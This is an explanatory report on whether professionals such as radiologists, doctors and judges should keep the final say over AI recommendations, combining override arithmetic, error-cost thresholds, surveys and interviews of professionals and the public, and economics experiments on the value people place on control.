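# Why professionals keep the final say over AI in high-stakes decisions, and what the performance evidence shows

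## What final control is and how its effect is measured

Doctors, lenders, judges and other professionals increasingly work with AI systems that recommend a decision, such as a diagnosis, a loan refusal or a bail condition. In most of these settings, the professional sees the recommendation and then decides. *Final control*, or the final say, is the right to make the decision that takes effect, whatever the AI recommends. Professionals commonly want to keep this right, and the law often gives it to them. Neither the preference nor the law shows whether their decisions turn out better than the AI's recommendations would have, but researchers can test this by measuring outcomes.

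When a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath, the doctor may suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, and order a CT scan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a hospital system where an AI analyses each of these scans as it enters the queue. If the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and displays a bright orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious spot. If the radiologist checks the spot and the hundreds of other images, finds no clot and signs a report of a clear scan, the patient is not treated for a clot, despite the alert. Radiologists in that system declined to confirm about 16% of the AI's positive flags.

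The radiologist's decision is an *override*, a professional's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. It would also be an override if the AI had found nothing and the radiologist had diagnosed a clot.

### What a person can hand over

Handing a task to a machine can mean at least four things: letting it do the work, letting it give advice, letting it decide, and letting someone other than the professional answer for the result. One can easily happen without another. An AI could draft the whole radiology report while the radiologist still decided whether to sign it. A hospital could accept the AI's negative readings without involving a radiologist and still take on liability for every clot the AI missed.

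*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes between the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to act on a recommendation in research teams. It also points out that formal authority can differ from real influence. Whoever selects the evidence and options that reach the decision-maker shapes the decision without having the right to approve it, and approval becomes a formality if the person giving it cannot inspect the evidence, ask for more checks or reject the recommendation. A radiologist with ten seconds per scan, for example, may have the final say only formally. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults (members of the public, not professionals) in which respondents also distinguished between doing and deciding, often favouring letting AI carry out much of a task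 while a person kept some oversight or the final authority.

*Human oversight* is the legal term for arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop an AI system. It is broader than final control, since an official who can switch off a loan-scoring system oversees it without deciding any single application. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person can fairly be held to account. One might arise if a hospital handed the decision to an AI system and no one had agreed to answer for it.

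### Three results to compare

To judge how the final say affects outcomes, researchers need three results on the same kind of case. The first is how well the person does unaided. The second is *AI alone*, the result of following the AI's recommendation unchanged. The third is the *human-AI combination*, the result when a person sees the AI's output and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these results to define two kinds of success. *Augmentation* means the combination does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

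Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. Both tasks show augmentation, because people did better with the AI than without it. The bird task also shows synergy, because the combination did better than either people or the AI alone.

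Testing whether final control helps means keeping the AI fixed and changing who decides. In the hotel-review task, AI advice raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, which shows that the advice helped. But people who had the advice and made the final decision were four points less accurate than the AI alone, so their involvement lowered accuracy. A study that omits the AI-alone result therefore cannot show whether final control helps, however large the improvement it reports.

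Most studies don't report how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of people working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included a result for the AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The performance of AI alone is sometimes hard to measure. If a judge imposes cash bail, nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released without it, so nobody can check a recommendation to release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution for experiments that show the judge the recommendation in randomly chosen cases. When the judge and the algorithm choose the same thing, the outcome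 is the same either way, so the comparison with AI alone depends only on the cases where they disagree. Some of the outcomes in those cases were never observed, so the method gives a range for the difference rather than a single figure, but the range can be narrow enough to be useful.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Because only disagreements count, a short formula gives the effect of the final say on any yes/no decision. Let *d* be the share of all cases in which the professional overrides the AI, and let *q* be the share of those overrides in which the professional is right. With only two possible answers, exactly one of the two parties is right in every disagreement. So a share *q* of the overrides turn an AI error into a correct decision, and the remaining 1 − *q* turn a correct recommendation into an error. Relative to AI alone:

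change in accuracy = *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, a radiologist overrides the AI on 100, so *d* is 10%. If *q* is 40%, the overrides fix 40 errors and introduce 60, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If *q* is 70%, they fix 70 and introduce 30, and accuracy rises by 4 points. The radiologist's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a radiologist who is less accurate than the AI on average can still improve on it if more than half of their overrides are correct.

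Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result. Where the AI is the more accurate of the two, the combination beats both of them if and only if overrides are right more than half the time. (This assumes that the professional never rejects an answer on which they and the AI already agree.) They also print counts from clinical studies in which doctors gave a first opinion, saw the AI's answer and then decided, and two of these show how the formula works on real decisions:

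| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Combination | *d* | *q* | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, simulated AI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 29% | 45% | −3 points |
| Colorectal endoscopy, real AI tool | 77% | 73% | 80% | 15% | 74% | +7 points |

The knee readers overrode the AI in well over a quarter of their readings. Slightly less than half of those overrides were correct, so the readers lost most of the AI's advantage.

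When a question has more than two possible answers, two parties who disagree can both be wrong, and *d*(2*q* − 1) no longer holds exactly. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies the override rate by the difference between the share of overrides that correct an error and the share that introduce one. Ma and Zhang studied language models overruling a majority vote on mathematics problems, but the same formula applies to people. They also found that a stricter rule for overriding reduced the number of overrides without consistently making them more reliable. The same could easily happen at a hospital that asks its radiologists to overrule the AI less often. The request would lower *d*, but whether it raised *q* would depend on which overrides disappeared.

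Both *d* and *q* must describe decisions made after the professional has seen the AI's output. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* covers 95 disagreements between radiologists and an AI over lung-clot scans. The AI was right in about seven in ten of them, but the radiologists had read the scans without its output, and some might have changed their minds if they had seen it.

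The formula also helps separate two familiar errors. *Algorithm aversion* means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed them. Aversion lowers accuracy directly by adding poor overrides. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. This doesn't lower accuracy compared with AI alone, since the AI would have made the same mistake, but the professional misses the gain from a correct override. The harm shows up only in comparison with the professional working alone, in cases where a doctor would have been right unaided but changed their answer because of the AI.

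### When one error is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same, which is clearly wrong for lung clots. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates above 30% for untreated clots and below 10% for treated ones. Giving a healthy patient blood thinners risks bleeding but is usually much less dangerous than missing a clot.

One standard method uses the risk at which a person would accept treatment to infer how much worse they consider a missed disease than an unnecessary treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. A 20% risk means odds of one to four, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses a threshold of 5%, which implies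 that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Suppose a missed clot is *c* times as bad as a needless treatment. When a radiologist dismisses an AI flag, a correct dismissal avoids a needless treatment and a wrong one leaves a clot untreated. Dismissals do more good than harm only if *q*, the share that are correct, exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). The radiologist must therefore be right more than 80% of the time if *c* is 4, and more than 95% if *c* is 19. When the radiologist instead diagnoses a clot that the AI did not find, the threshold is lower, at 1/(1 + *c*), or 20% if *c* is 4.

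This weighting can reverse the conclusion drawn from accuracy alone. Suppose *c* is 4, so that one missed clot counts as much as four needless treatments. If a radiologist dismisses 100 of the AI's clot diagnoses and is right about 70, the number of correct decisions rises by 40. But patients are worse off, because the 30 missed clots count as much as 120 needless treatments and the dismissals prevented only 70. If the radiologist instead adds 100 diagnoses and is right about only 40, accuracy falls. Patients are still better off, because catching 40 clots counts as much as preventing 160 needless treatments and the radiologist has caused only 60.

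A single *q* for all overrides can therefore mislead, so a study of a high-stakes decision should count the two directions separately. It must also state whose valuation of the errors it uses. Ben-Michael and colleagues fix the weight of a missed case at one and vary the weight of a false alarm, so readers can see under which valuations the data support one system over another.

### Private information and the broken leg

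A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be right in most of their disagreements with it, because they may have information the AI lacks. The best-known illustration comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas in the 1950s. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's past habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, and will almost certainly be right.

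The broken leg is *private information*, a fact relevant to the case that the professional has and the AI lacks. Professionals often have such information. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection agency whose algorithm used only a family's history, while the workers could also see the current concerns. The agency chose this arrangement partly to remind workers that their diligence still mattered.

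A professional who has more information than the AI also has to recognise which facts are broken legs, meaning decisive enough to justify overriding it. Suppose a doctor overrides the AI in 1% of cases because of a decisive fact, and is right in 95% of them. Accuracy rises by 0.9 points. If the same doctor also overrides the AI on a hunch in another 9% of cases, and is right in 40% of those, accuracy falls by 1.8 points, leaving it 0.9 points lower overall than if the doctor had never intervened. Campagner and colleagues similarly say that the person has to identify broken-leg cases more often than they invent exceptions.

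According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people tend to mistakenly treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same facts. If a radiologist and an AI react to the same shadow on the same image, they have not made two separate findings. In the paper's model, even imperfect decision-makers benefit from the AI when their evidence overlaps little with its evidence, but as the AI improves, acting on its recommendation alone eventually does better. So a *q* measured with one system may not hold for its successor.

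When missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, keeping the final say lowers accuracy only if *q*, the share of overrides that are correct, is below one half. When a missed case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, overrides that dismiss an alarm make outcomes worse overall if their *q* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). For overrides that raise an alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + *c*).

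## What professionals say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can show whether and why professionals want the final say, but not whether they use it well. Their reasons still matter because some are claims about *q*, the share of overrides that are correct, and researchers can check those claims against outcomes.

According to Health Imaging's *Skepticism and optimism*, Michaela Cellina of the Fatebenefratelli Sacco Hospital in Milan and her colleagues surveyed more than 230 radiologists, and 85% said that radiologists should have the final say on reports. Two-thirds saw AI as an opportunity for their field rather than a threat to their careers. But just under 40% had any experience of AI in their current jobs, so more than half of those who wanted the final say had none.

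Experience with AI does not seem to remove the preference for keeping the final say. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had worked with AI in the clinic or in research. Fifteen spoke of retaining human oversight. That doesn't quite show that they wanted final control, because oversight is a broader idea and the interview guide already listed it as a topic. Only four mentioned radiologists losing their jobs to AI, so fear of replacement was not their main concern, or at least not the main one they were willing to discuss.

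The largest survey asked physicians about their role in choosing AI tools, which is slightly different from having the final say over the tools' results. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. When asked about the adoption of AI in their practice, 55% wanted to be consulted and 30% wanted to be responsible. Together, these 85% wanted a say in which tools were adopted, but not necessarily control over how the tools were then used. A doctor could help choose a system for reading heart traces and then be content for it to issue normal results unreviewed.

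Most of these physicians were also not using AI for the kind of decision this report covers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Nearly half would never or rarely want a patient to use AI to interpret a pathology result (49%) or a radiology image or report (46%). They may believe that interpreting tests is a doctor's job, or they may just doubt that an untrained person can do it well with a chatbot.

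For other occupations, Wheeler and colleagues summarise an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US professions. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents, which is a weaker demand than the final say. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. Neither this summary nor the medical surveys give separate figures for loan officers, portfolio managers or other finance professionals, so they don't show whether people in finance feel the same way as doctors.

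### Trusting the AI and still wanting to decide

*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study of cardiac rehabilitation, suggests that professionals keep the final say even when they trust AI. The researchers recruited 16 professionals who counsel people at risk of heart disease on exercise. Each reviewed a year of data on activity, sleep, sitting time and blood pressure for six invented patients, and adjusted a draft exercise plan for each one. They saw charts for all six patients and also saw summaries written by a language model for three of them.

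Participants rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average, but in the interviews afterwards, several still said that final responsibility should stay with the professional. Some said AI could suggest ways to be more active but should not prescribe exercise, which they thought takes screening and expertise. The system they had used did not prescribe anything, so they were commenting on a kind of tool they had not tried.

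The two answers are compatible because a professional can trust a summary and still think that choosing the plan is their job. The trust question was about whether a summary was accurate, reliable and clinically appropriate, while the remarks about responsibility were about what happens to the patient next.

A Dutch clinician made the same distinction in *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), a study based on interviews with 11 clinicians from fields including surgery, oncology and general practice. The clinician welcomed AI as an objective check that could correct a doctor's tunnel vision about a patient, but pointed out that a doctor who trusts a device must still take responsibility for the decision, and asked how anyone could feel comfortable with that "when it's not your own thought". If this view is common, more accurate AI will not be enough to persuade professionals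 to hand over decisions.

Clinicians also seem to accept AI partly because they keep final control. Two of Röber's interviewees worried that AI would put distance between them and their patients. Four others did not, because they expected to stay in charge of the decision wherever the medical information came from. We therefore can't infer much from their generally favourable view of AI about how they would view a system that decided by itself. The sample probably also overrepresents people with strong opinions. Röber and colleagues recruited through personal networks and say that clinicians interested in the subject were more likely to take part.

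### Interviews in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) offers the widest comparison between professions. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Yu, Talwalkar and their colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States for 45 to 60 minutes each: six in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five of the 16 were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. The legal findings rest on one of these researchers and one practitioner.

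The interviewers wanted to know why professionals choose to regularly consult an AI tool that their organisation provides. They call this choice *adoption*, and distinguish it from *reliance*, which is how often a person replaces their own judgment with the AI's. Neither is the same as final control, since a judge could consult a risk score in every case and keep complete authority over bail. But when people explain why they avoid a tool, they often describe which tasks they think professionals should do themselves.

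Yu and Talwalkar group the answers into four factors:

- **The decision-maker's background.** This covers professional experience and personal leanings. Specialists tended to trust their own judgment, whereas journalists, who often write about subjects outside their expertise, were more open to help.
- **Perceptions of the model.** Participants worried about invented facts and opaque reasoning, and some found it hard to tell a good model from a bad one.
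- **Consequences for the decision-maker.** These include lawsuits, loss of a licence, damage to reputation and extra work.
- **Perceived implications for others.** Participants thought about their employers, who might want faster output, and about the patients or clients on the receiving end.

Professions differed in how they used the same kind of AI tool. Journalists, lawyers and public health workers described using AI to search and organise large collections of documents. Medical participants said that doctors seldom use it to go through patient histories, although the task looks similar and could save them a lot of time. These participants doubted that such tools were safe or added much, and they worried about malpractice claims. Doctors were happy, however, to have AI turn medical text into language a patient could follow. Neither legal participant mentioned using AI to adapt a message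 to its audience, and Yu and Talwalkar suggest that lawyers place a high value on speaking to people directly. Only two people were interviewed about law, so this difference could easily be chance.

Stakes mattered in every field. One medical participant found it much easier to imagine AI simplifying administration than making decisions that affect patients. Ease of checking also mattered. A wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed for months or forever, but a public health worker was comfortable asking AI for a spreadsheet formula because a wrong formula fails to work.

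### Why they want to decide

The reasons professionals give in these studies fall roughly into five groups: knowledge of the patient or client, doubts about the model, liability, duty and professional identity. These overlap in practice, but they have different implications for when a professional should defer to the AI.

Many professionals say they know things about the case that the AI does not. Röber's interviewees mentioned patients' wishes, beliefs and preferences, which the data usually leave out and which can justify different treatment for two people with the same test results. Radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich said that a tool built to find prostate tumours may miss a rectal cancer on the same scan, and eight of the 18 said that an ideal AI would need a more complete view of the patient. If these professionals are right, overrides based on such information should usually be correct.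 A study that records the reason for each override could test this.

Part of the argument is about what patients want, though, rather than accuracy. An AI may estimate a patient's risk perfectly and still be wrong to recommend an operation, because the patient would rather live with a slightly higher risk. A study that scores decisions only by whether a disease was present would miss why a doctor was right to depart from that recommendation.

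Professionals doubt the model partly because of its error rate, but they also object that they can't question it. A legal expert interviewed by Yu and Talwalkar compared a score predicting whether a defendant will reoffend with the older practice of calling a probation officer or another expert. A defence lawyer could cross-examine the expert and challenge their qualifications, but can't do either with a score. A medical participant said that doctors routinely ask colleagues for second opinions and discuss them, whereas many AI tools only give one recommendation. Several participants were more positive about chatbots because they allow some back-and-forth.

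For *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025), Watkins, Moss and colleagues interviewed engineers building human-AI systems and drew on two years of work with people using an AI assistant in manufacturing. They studied trust, mistrust and what they call *contextual controls*, ways for a person to know and change what an interaction is for. They did not measure whether experts want the final say. In one session, the team asked a worker to hold a bearing up to a camera. He hesitated because he had already demonstrated his task many times and assumed they knew what a bearing looked like. The team had not told him that they had moved from teaching the system about tasks to teaching it about objects.

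Watkins and colleagues argue that designers should give people ways to act on their mistrust, for example by letting them inspect the system's logs or edit the data it stores. Some professionals who ask for the final say might accept less authority if they could examine the system properly. This is a guess, since none of these studies gave people that choice, but it would be worth testing. Better access probably wouldn't satisfy someone whose main worry is being sued.

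Professionals repeatedly raise liability as a concern. Physicians in the American Medical Association survey ranked clear liability frameworks highest among seven regulatory actions that could increase their trust in AI, and 31% put them first. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an adverse outcome from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. One medical participant in Yu and Talwalkar's study argued that a doctor who carries the liability and pays for the insurance does not want instructions from an algorithm unless somebody takes the liability away. Fear of liability can affect how people behave, whatever courts have done.

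This argument explains why people who will be blamed for a decision want to make it, but it doesn't show that they should be the ones blamed. If the manufacturer or the hospital accepted liability, the doctor would lose this reason for wanting the final say. Some AI vendors have begun offering to compensate law firms for losses caused by a chatbot's errors. The legal researcher in Yu and Talwalkar's study replied that the lawyer is still solely responsible to the client for any mistake.

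That reply is about duty, which is harder to transfer than a financial risk. Clinicians told Yu and Talwalkar that they must put the patient first even when a hospital would like them to see more people each day, and one said that the treatment that looks best objectively may be worse for a particular patient. On this view, a doctor owes the patient a decision the doctor has personally thought through, and a more accurate AI does not fulfil that duty. A critic could say that the doctor mainly owes the patient a good outcome, and that insisting on personal judgment is a poor way to fulfil the duty if that judgment is usually worse than the AI's.

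Professional identity is the reason people are least likely to state outright, so it has to be inferred from which tasks they want to keep for themselves. A public health participant admitted to "a little bit of bias" in favour of writing everything personally. The legal practitioner recalled how valuable it once was to be the young lawyer who had read every document in a case. In the cardiac study, the professionals who ruled out AI for prescribing exercise were protecting the task that most defined their expertise, while two participants thought AI support would suit general practitioners and others with less training in exercise.

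This may be because professionals are defending their territory. It may also be because specialists in exercise know more about it than general practitioners do, so they have less to gain from AI advice and are more likely to be right when they override it. Both explanations predict the same answers in an interview, so only outcomes could distinguish them. If specialists override the AI more often than general practitioners and are no more accurate when they do, the second explanation looks weak.

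Professionals also worry about losing their skills. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about this, and 70% were somewhat or very concerned about it happening to medical students and residents, compared with 28% for themselves. A radiologist told Chupetlovska and colleagues that training with AI always switched on would be like learning to drive only in automatic cars. The risk of losing skills is a good reason for doctors to keep reading some scans unaided, but a weaker reason for giving them the final say, because a doctor who has the final say but approves the AI's readings all day may still lose the skill.

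Of the reasons professionals give, doubts about the model are likely to become outdated fastest. Yu and Talwalkar finished their interviews in October 2024, and one participant had already found that a model no longer produced an offensive racial stereotype it had given earlier. Claims to have information the AI lacks may also weaken as hospitals give AI systems more of the patient's record. Duty and identity don't depend on the technology in the same way, so professionals who cite them could, without contradicting themselves, still want the final say after seeing evidence that their overrides do harm on average.

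### What the public says

The public mostly wants a person involved too. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of Swiss adults before and after ChatGPT's release, with 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023. They asked about the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. The table gives the average across all seven.

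| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI, independently | 8% | 7% |
| An AI, but a person always checks and steps in if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| A person, with advice from an AI | 42% | 41% |
| A person, with no AI involved | 18% | 26% |

How many of these people want human final control depends on whether the second option counts. Under that option, a person always checks the AI's decision and can change it, which arguably gives that person the final say. If it counts, 92% of respondents in 2023 wanted human final control. If only the last two options count, 66% did. The share of radiologists who wanted the final say on reports, 85%, falls between these figures, but the questions differ too much to tell whether professionals are more or less protective of human control than the public.

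The clearest change was that the share of people who wanted no AI at all rose from 18% to 26%. For the most serious decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or stopping a therapy, the share was about 40% in 2023. No survey of professionals found rejection close to this level, though several recruited only people who already used AI. Demand for human control over loans also rose but stayed lower than for medical diagnosis. These answers are now more than three years old, and surveys from two points in time can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change.

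The American adults surveyed by Wheeler and colleagues, all of whom had used AI before, were more willing to delegate. They rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.95 for medicine and physical health, and 1.51 for mental health. About one in ten answers for medical tasks and about one in six for financial tasks were a 4. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, but concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

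The evidence that these respondents often wanted to keep the final authority is weaker than it might seem. Those who wanted at least some AI help described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve, override or decide, while 66% asked for some kind of help or collaboration. The question did not ask who should decide, so people who took their own authority for granted may not have mentioned it. Still, the gap between 8.8% on this open question and 85% on a direct one suggests that wording strongly affects the answers.

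Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, collected usable questionnaires from 1,534 people waiting for scans at an Irish breast clinic in 2024. Two-thirds (66%) said they would prefer a radiologist to review their mammogram even if AI were more accurate. Most (61%) agreed to a reading by a radiologist and an AI together, but only 10% agreed to a reading by AI alone. A Royal College of Radiologists survey cited in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly found that 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, while 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

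The Irish question is valuable because it removes the most common justification for human control, that the person is better at the task. Most patients wanted the radiologist anyway. Some may not have believed the premise, and their answers about a hypothetical machine had no consequences for them. But if patients mean it, a doctor who keeps the final say is respecting their wishes, which gives the argument from duty some support. Asking radiologists the same question would help show whether those who want the final say would give it up for an AI that had proved more accurate than they are.

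### Stated views and actual decisions

Professionals' opinions of an AI are a poor guide to how they use its advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud as they chose treatments for real past cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. When the researchers added explanations of these recommendations, clinicians found the AI more useful and felt more confident in their own decisions, but the rate at which their decisions matched the AI's did not appear to change.

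Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians responded to the AI in four ways. Some ignored it throughout. Some relied on it for at least part of every decision. Others considered each recommendation and either accepted or rejected it whole. A fourth group negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation while changing or postponing others. For example, a doctor might give the suggested fluids but wait an hour before starting the drug. Clinicians in all four groups could sincerely say in a survey that doctors should have the final say, although they would exercise it in very different ways.

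Negotiation also makes overrides harder to measure. A doctor who takes half of the AI's advice has neither accepted nor rejected it, so the yes/no formula for *d* and *q* does not apply directly. The study also could not show whether the clinicians' changes helped, because nobody knows the best treatment for an individual patient with sepsis. The clinicians may have had excellent reasons for departing from the AI, but testing whether their changes helped would require patient outcomes, or at least cases with known answers.

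## Experiments on how much people value control

A professional who wants the final say may expect to decide better than the AI, or may prefer to decide even if the result is slightly worse. Surveys rarely separate these motives, although the Irish breast clinic survey tried to by asking patients to assume that the AI was more accurate. Economists separate them more reliably by measuring what people expect from each option, letting them choose for real money, and checking whether they give up expected earnings to stay in charge.

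### Putting a price on control

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had people play a game in which one player, the principal, could keep the right to make a decision or delegate it to a subordinate. Principals often kept it even when delegating was in their financial interest.

That result alone doesn't prove that people value control for its own sake. A principal may keep the decision because she expects the subordinate to be lazy, or because she dislikes not knowing what he will do. To rule out these explanations, the researcher has to know what the principal expected.

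In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's answer to a different one. Judging by the chances of success they stated, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had only wanted to earn the most. They actually did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to sacrifice between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves.

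An earlier version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler's *The Control Premium* (2012), describes the design in detail and reports slightly different percentages. Participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware, previewed 20 logic questions for 15 seconds each. Ten came from the quiz they would take and ten from their partner's. After each preview, they estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would later answer that question correctly. They learned about the bets only after making these estimates. For each bet, the screen showed one of their estimates for themselves and one for the partner, and they chose whose answer would determine whether they won $20.

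The researchers also gave participants a financial reason to state their estimates honestly. The computer drew a random probability and compared it with a participant's estimate for one question. When her estimate was higher, she won $20 if the answer to that question was correct. When it was lower, she played a lottery that paid $20 with the drawn probability. Someone who exaggerated her own chances would sometimes have to rely on her answer when the lottery offered a better chance of winning.

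Because the prize was always $20, the price of control is easy to calculate. Suppose a participant gives herself a 40% chance of being right and her partner a 50% chance. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up 10 percentage points of a $20 prize, or $2. More generally, let *p*<sub>s</sub> be her estimate for herself, *p*<sub>m</sub> her estimate for the partner, and *k* the largest disadvantage she will accept to stay in control. She bets on herself whenever

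*p*<sub>s</sub> − *p*<sub>m</sub> > −*k*

and control is worth *k* × $20 to her. Of the 84 participants whose choices the researchers could analyse individually, 69 behaved as if they had a fixed cut-off of this kind. The average *k* was between 3 and 6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers treated people whose choices were compatible with a range of cut-offs. This puts the value of control at $0.62 to $1.19 per bet, when the average bet earned about $8.

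The design also separates the preference for control from overconfidence. People who judged the chances accurately and cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. In the 2012 version, participants did so in 59.9% of choices, compared with the 56.3% expected if they had followed their stated beliefs and cared only about money. So roughly two-thirds of the excess came from overrating themselves and one-third from paying for control. If professionals are similar, showing them how often they and the AI are right might correct their overconfidence, but it would not change their preference for control.

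When the two estimates were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, although their beliefs implied 53.8%. But they almost always picked the better bet when the estimates were more than 20 points apart. The preference for control also varied between participants. On the stricter way of estimating cut-offs, 18 of the 69 consistent participants paid for control, six paid to avoid it and 45 did neither. The average therefore describes few individuals well, and the same could be true of doctors or judges.

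Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value control without asking about their beliefs. Participants, mainly students in Zurich, played principals and agents running a project. Whoever held the right to decide chose between two versions of the project and how much effort to put in. More effort cost more money but raised the chance of success. The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision, without knowing what effort he had chosen. At that level of effort, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, whatever she guesses about the agent.

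In one of the ten games, success paid the principal 220 points if she ran the project her way and 190 if the agent ran it his way, while failure paid 100. Her most profitable effort was 60, which gave a 60% chance of success and cost her 36 points, so she would earn 136 points on average. She would also average 136 if she delegated to an agent who put in an effort of 40, because he would bear the cost of that effort. A principal who cared only about average earnings should therefore have delegated to any agent who put in 40 or more. If she instead required an effort of at least 60, she would delegate only when it earned her an average of at least 154 points, so control was worth 18 points to her.

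She might also have held out because she disliked risk or cared what the agent earned. To account for this, Bartling and colleagues later showed each principal the two gambles her choices had created, without mentioning the earlier game or who had been in control. They asked what guaranteed payment she would accept in place of each. On average, principals valued the gamble from delegating 16.7% more than the gamble from keeping control. In the earlier game, they had treated the two as equally good when one came with control, so control itself must have been worth the difference to them.

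Participants valued control more when payoffs were higher and when the principal's and agent's interests were closer. The effect of closer interests is surprising if people mainly keep control to protect themselves from someone who wants something else. The effect of higher payoffs suggests that the preference for control doesn't vanish when more is at stake. But participants earned only about 75 Swiss francs on average for two to three hours, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens when a patient's life is at stake.

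Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found that participants delegated too little, even given how good they thought they were, both when they could gain money and when they could lose it. The data indicate that participants knew this was costing them money. More persuasive evidence that the delegate is better may therefore do very little to change how much such people delegate.

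### Handing the decision to an algorithm

The delegate in these experiments was usually another person, so participants may have disliked being subject to somebody else's will. An algorithm has no such will, so people might give up control to it more easily, but they might also trust it less.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf offered the same participants an AI delegate and a human one, in one experiment on hiring and another on forecasting. Participants used both too little, even though the researchers had told them that the delegates performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of AI were the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that some apparent algorithm aversion is a general wish to decide for oneself. Overconfidence may still explain part of the result,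 though, because participants may not have believed that the delegates were better.

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In 2015 they reported that people avoid even a superior algorithm once they have seen it err. In 2018 they found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that a wish for authorship, or having had some part in producing the outcome, can explain this second result.

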